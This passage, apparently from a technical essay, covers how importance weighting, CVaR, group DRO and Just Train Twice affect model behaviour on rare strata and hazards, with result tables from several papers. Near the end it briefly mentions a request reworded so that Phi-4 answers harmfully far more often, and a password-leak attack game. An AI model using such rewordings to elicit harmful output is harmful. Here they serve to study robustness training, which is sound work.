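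L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, keeps a from growing and so preserves some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that this also worked in real networks, but they were uneasy about it because the influence of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with how serious the errors are. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, partially restores it, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained formally why the effect fades, based on the fact that gradient descent tends to find solutions with wide margins.

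Giving training examples different weights, as group DRO and CVaR do, does not necessarily improve behaviour on rare inputs. One example is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained from zero by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so the result is always a sum of multiples of those inputs. Only one such sum fits every example exactly. Any weighting that reaches a perfect fit therefore produces the same model, whether it emphasises hazards, high losses or neither.

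Real networks are not linear, and developers can stop training early. But the example shows that a training objective works by setting how a model trades some errors on the training data against others. When a model makes no errors on that data, the average loss, the CVaR, the highest loss and the loss in every stratum are all close to zero, so there is no trade-off to make. Its behaviour on new hazards then depends on its inductive bias and on which hazards were in the data.

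### Sampling the tail

*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of minimising CVaR and shows how much the training method matters even when the objective is the same. The standard method draws random batches and applies the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. At α = 1%, only about ten examples in a batch of 1,000 affect the network, and the formula multiplies the gradient of each by 100. The paper's own method uses a sampler that gradually learns which examples have high losses and draws those more often, and the network updates on them with gradients of ordinary size.

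On the CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained with the standard CVaR method reached 59% accuracy, while those trained with CVaR and the adaptive sampler reached 94%, the same as ordinary training. With the adaptive sampler, networks exceeded 85% accuracy on the training images after seven passes through the data, compared with nine for ordinary training. The standard CVaR method never got above 70%. Both CVaR methods had the same objective, so the difference between them came from the sampling.

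The benefit in the tail was small, however. The CVaR was 2.36 with the adaptive sampler and 2.49 with ordinary training, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. And the method that failed to learn had the lowest CVaR of all, at 2.02. The same thing happened with simpler models on Adult, a set of census records with two classes:

| Training method on Adult | Accuracy | Mean loss | CVaR at α = 1% |
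|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (mean loss) | 85% | 0.32 | 3.13 |
| CVaR with the adaptive sampler | 85% | 0.37 | 1.95 |
| CVaR with random batches | 71% | 0.69 | 0.70 |

A model that gives both classes a probability of 50% in every case always has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so its CVaR is also 0.69, lower than that of either useful model. It avoids large losses because it never makes a confident prediction. Curi and colleagues explain that training with random batches had produced almost exactly this model. A developer who judged the three models by CVaR alone would pick the one that has learned least, which is another reason to include the mean in the criterion.

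They also tested what happens when the mix of inputs changes. For eight datasets, they removed most of the common class from the training data, so that it became the rare one, and left the test data unchanged. Average accuracy was 51% with ordinary training and 62% with the adaptive sampler. Duplicating the rare examples to balance the classes raised the adaptive sampler's accuracy to 68%. But when they made the test data even more lopsided than the training data, the same duplication lowered its accuracy from 89% to 72%. Balancing the training data prepares a model for balanced inputs, and it can lower accuracy if the real inputs are far from balanced.

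The benefit also depended on the network. When Curi and colleagues made some categories of CIFAR-10 scarce in training, the adaptive sampler did much better than ordinary training with one type of network and about the same with another, ResNet-18. They suggest that ResNet-18 may have fitted the training images perfectly, which would have reduced both the mean and the CVaR of the training loss to zero.

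### Strata that make up 1% of the data

The clearest successes for a changed objective come from datasets with a misleading shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, compared five training methods on four of them:

- Waterbirds is the set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Few of the blond people are men.
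- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The model has to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can lean on those.
- CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, and toxic comments mention certain religions and other groups more often.

In each dataset, the stratum on which ordinary training did worst made up about 1% of the training examples. Group DRO, which minimises the worst-stratum risk, needs a stratum label for every training example, but the other methods do not. CVaR training concentrates on the examples with the highest losses at each point in training. Learning from Failure trains two models together, one designed to rely on shortcuts, and gives more weight to the examples on which that model does poorly.

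Just Train Twice, the method Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues propose, is simpler. They train a model in the ordinary way but stop it early, before it has had time to memorise the exceptions. They list the training examples it gets wrong, copy each of these a fixed number of times, and train a new model on the enlarged dataset. The first figure in each cell is average accuracy, and the second is accuracy on the worst stratum:

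| Dataset | Ordinary (ERM) | CVaR | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 96.0% / 75.9% | 91.2% / 78.0% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 82.5% / 64.4% | 85.1% / 77.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 82.0% / 68.0% | 80.8% / 70.2% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 92.5% / 60.5% | 92.5% / 58.8% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

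Group DRO did best on the worst stratum every time, with an average gain of about 21 percentage points over ordinary training. Just Train Twice gained 16 points and CVaR gained 6. These gains show that changing how a network is trained can change what it does on rare inputs.

On CelebA, Just Train Twice cut the error rate on the worst stratum, blond men, from 52.8% to 18.9%, but average accuracy fell by 7.6 points. If blond men make up 0.9% of the images in use, as they do in the training data, the new model makes about three fewer errors on them in every 1,000 images and 79 more on everyone else. A developer who minimises expected loss would accept this only if an error on a blond man were at least 26 times as bad as any other. For group DRO, the threshold is about eight, so knowing the strata greatly reduces the number of errors added elsewhere for each one prevented on blond men.

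### What the methods still need to know

Four of the five methods make no use of the strata during training, but the results in the table depend on them all the same. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the settings for every method, such as the length of training and the strength of the L2 penalty, by checking accuracy on the worst stratum in a separate validation set with labelled strata. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the gains vanished:

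| Accuracy on the worst stratum | Waterbirds, tuned for worst stratum | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst stratum | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All six figures from tuning for the average are below what ordinary training achieved with the better settings. Tuning for the average tended to select a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, the conditions in which Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of importance weights fade. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that group DRO needs a strong penalty or early stopping.

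The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst stratum stayed at 86.9% with 119 validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half that number. But if hazards occur once in 100,000 inputs, a random validation set would need 3 million inputs to include about 30 of them. A developer would have to collect hazards deliberately, and could then put some of them in the training data too.

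### Why a fixed list beats a moving one

CVaR training and Just Train Twice both emphasise examples with high losses, so it is surprising that Just Train Twice did much better. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared the examples each method emphasised. On Waterbirds, the worst stratum made up 1.2% of the training data and 19% of the examples that Just Train Twice selected. Its share of the examples that CVaR emphasised varied between 1% and 10% during training. Whenever the network improved on one kind of example, CVaR's emphasis shifted to another.

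Updating Just Train Twice's list during the second round of training makes the method more like CVaR. With an update every ten passes through the data, accuracy on the worst stratum fell from 86.7% to 77.1%. With an update every 50 passes, it was 88.6%, so only frequent updates seem to do harm.

Another test suggests that Just Train Twice works mainly by rebalancing the data rather than by picking out the first model's particular mistakes. When the researchers replaced every example on the list with a random one from the same stratum, which the first model may well have got right, accuracy on the worst stratum fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by six points when they removed the waterbirds over water from the list, even though those birds are not the difficult kind. Waterbirds of any sort are only 23% of the training data, and the list had been correcting that shortage as well.

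If so, simply balancing the classes should sometimes work as well as the more elaborate methods. On CivilComments, giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight produced about the same accuracy on the worst stratum as group DRO, and it requires no knowledge of the strata. That is a good reason to try balancing first, though it can only help if the neglected stratum belongs to an uncommon class.

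### Wrong labels and very rare hazards

A stratum that makes up 1% of the data is a thousand times more common than the hazards in the running example, which matters a great deal for methods that look for high losses.

Suppose the developer has 10 million training inputs, of which 100 are hazards, and one label in 1,000 is wrong, which makes 10,000 wrong labels. A good model's predictions differ from nearly all of these labels, and its loss on each is higher the more probability it assigns to the right answer. At α = 0.1%, the tail consists of the 10,000 examples with the highest loss, so wrong labels can fill most of it, while hazards can make up at most 1%. Minimising CVaR then mostly trains the model to reproduce labelling errors.

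Just Train Twice would have trouble even with perfect labels. If the first model performs like Model A, it gets about 100,000 routine inputs and 50 of the 100 hazards wrong. Hazards then make up 0.05% of the list of errors, 50 times their share of the data and a greater enrichment than the method achieved on any of the four datasets. But the other 50 hazards are not on the list, and even after the developer makes 50 copies of everything on it, hazards account for only about one training example in 6,000.

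A person can tell a wrong label from a hazard error, but a formula that uses only the loss cannot. At a minute each, checking the 10,000 examples with the highest losses would take about 170 hours. This would correct most of the wrong labels and might turn up enough hazard errors for someone to notice a pattern. Using high losses to choose examples for inspection is probably better than using them as a training objective.

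### Fine-tuning language models

The experiments on shortcuts and weights date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks far smaller than today's language models. Developers now usually train a large model on a lot of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples or scored answers. A large model can fit a small fine-tuning set completely, so weights on the rare examples could lose their effect there too. But fine-tuning often lasts only a few passes through the data, and stopping early helps preserve the weights' effect.

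Risk-averse fine-tuning scores the answers a model generates and trains the model mainly on the worst share α of them. The scarcity of hazards also limits this method. For example, Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully only about once in a million attempts before Angell and colleagues had it reworded. A batch of 10,000 answers to the original request would contain a harmful one about 1% of the time. In the remaining batches, the worst 1% of answers would be clumsy or unhelpful but not harmful, so the model would learn to avoid those lesser faults.

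The reworded request, with its estimated 19% chance of a harmful answer, produces failures in fewer samples. Ten thousand answers to it would include about 1,900 harmful ones, so even with ordinary training on the average score, a model would have plenty of failures to learn from. The examples that contractors wrote for Ziegler and colleagues served the same purpose.

Schwarzer and Niekum's password game allows a more direct comparison, because they trained language models on the same kinds of attack with two different objectives. Both objectives made leaks much rarer, so including the attacks in the training data seems to have mattered more than the choice of objective.

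Liu and Feng hope that large models will reduce the need for such data. People learn to drive in less than 100 hours, without practising most of the emergencies they might face, because they can reason about situations they have never seen. Liu and Feng think language and vision-language models are a promising way to give cars this ability, though they note that these models still generate false information. If they are right, pretraining could improve a model's behaviour on rare inputs more than any weighting a developer applies during fine-tuning.

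### Fifty thousand looks at the same hazard

Suppose the developer of Model A has the same 10 million training inputs, 100 of them hazards, and trains for 10,000 batches of 1,000. With random batches, the network trains on each hazard about once. If the developer fills half of every batch with hazards, it trains on each one about 50,000 times. Hazards now contribute to every update, so if the network's error rate on them was high only because common inputs outweighed them, it should fall quickly. Balancing, adaptive sampling and group DRO can produce this kind of improvement, and for strata that make up 1% of the data, they have raised accuracy by 20 points or more.

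But there are still only 100 hazards. A large network will have memorised them long before the 50,000th time it sees one, and after that neither the example weights nor the objective will affect it much. If all 100 come from one type of scanner, the training loss will not show how the model handles another. Adding a thousand hazards from other scanners would give the model new information under any of these objectives, including the plain average.
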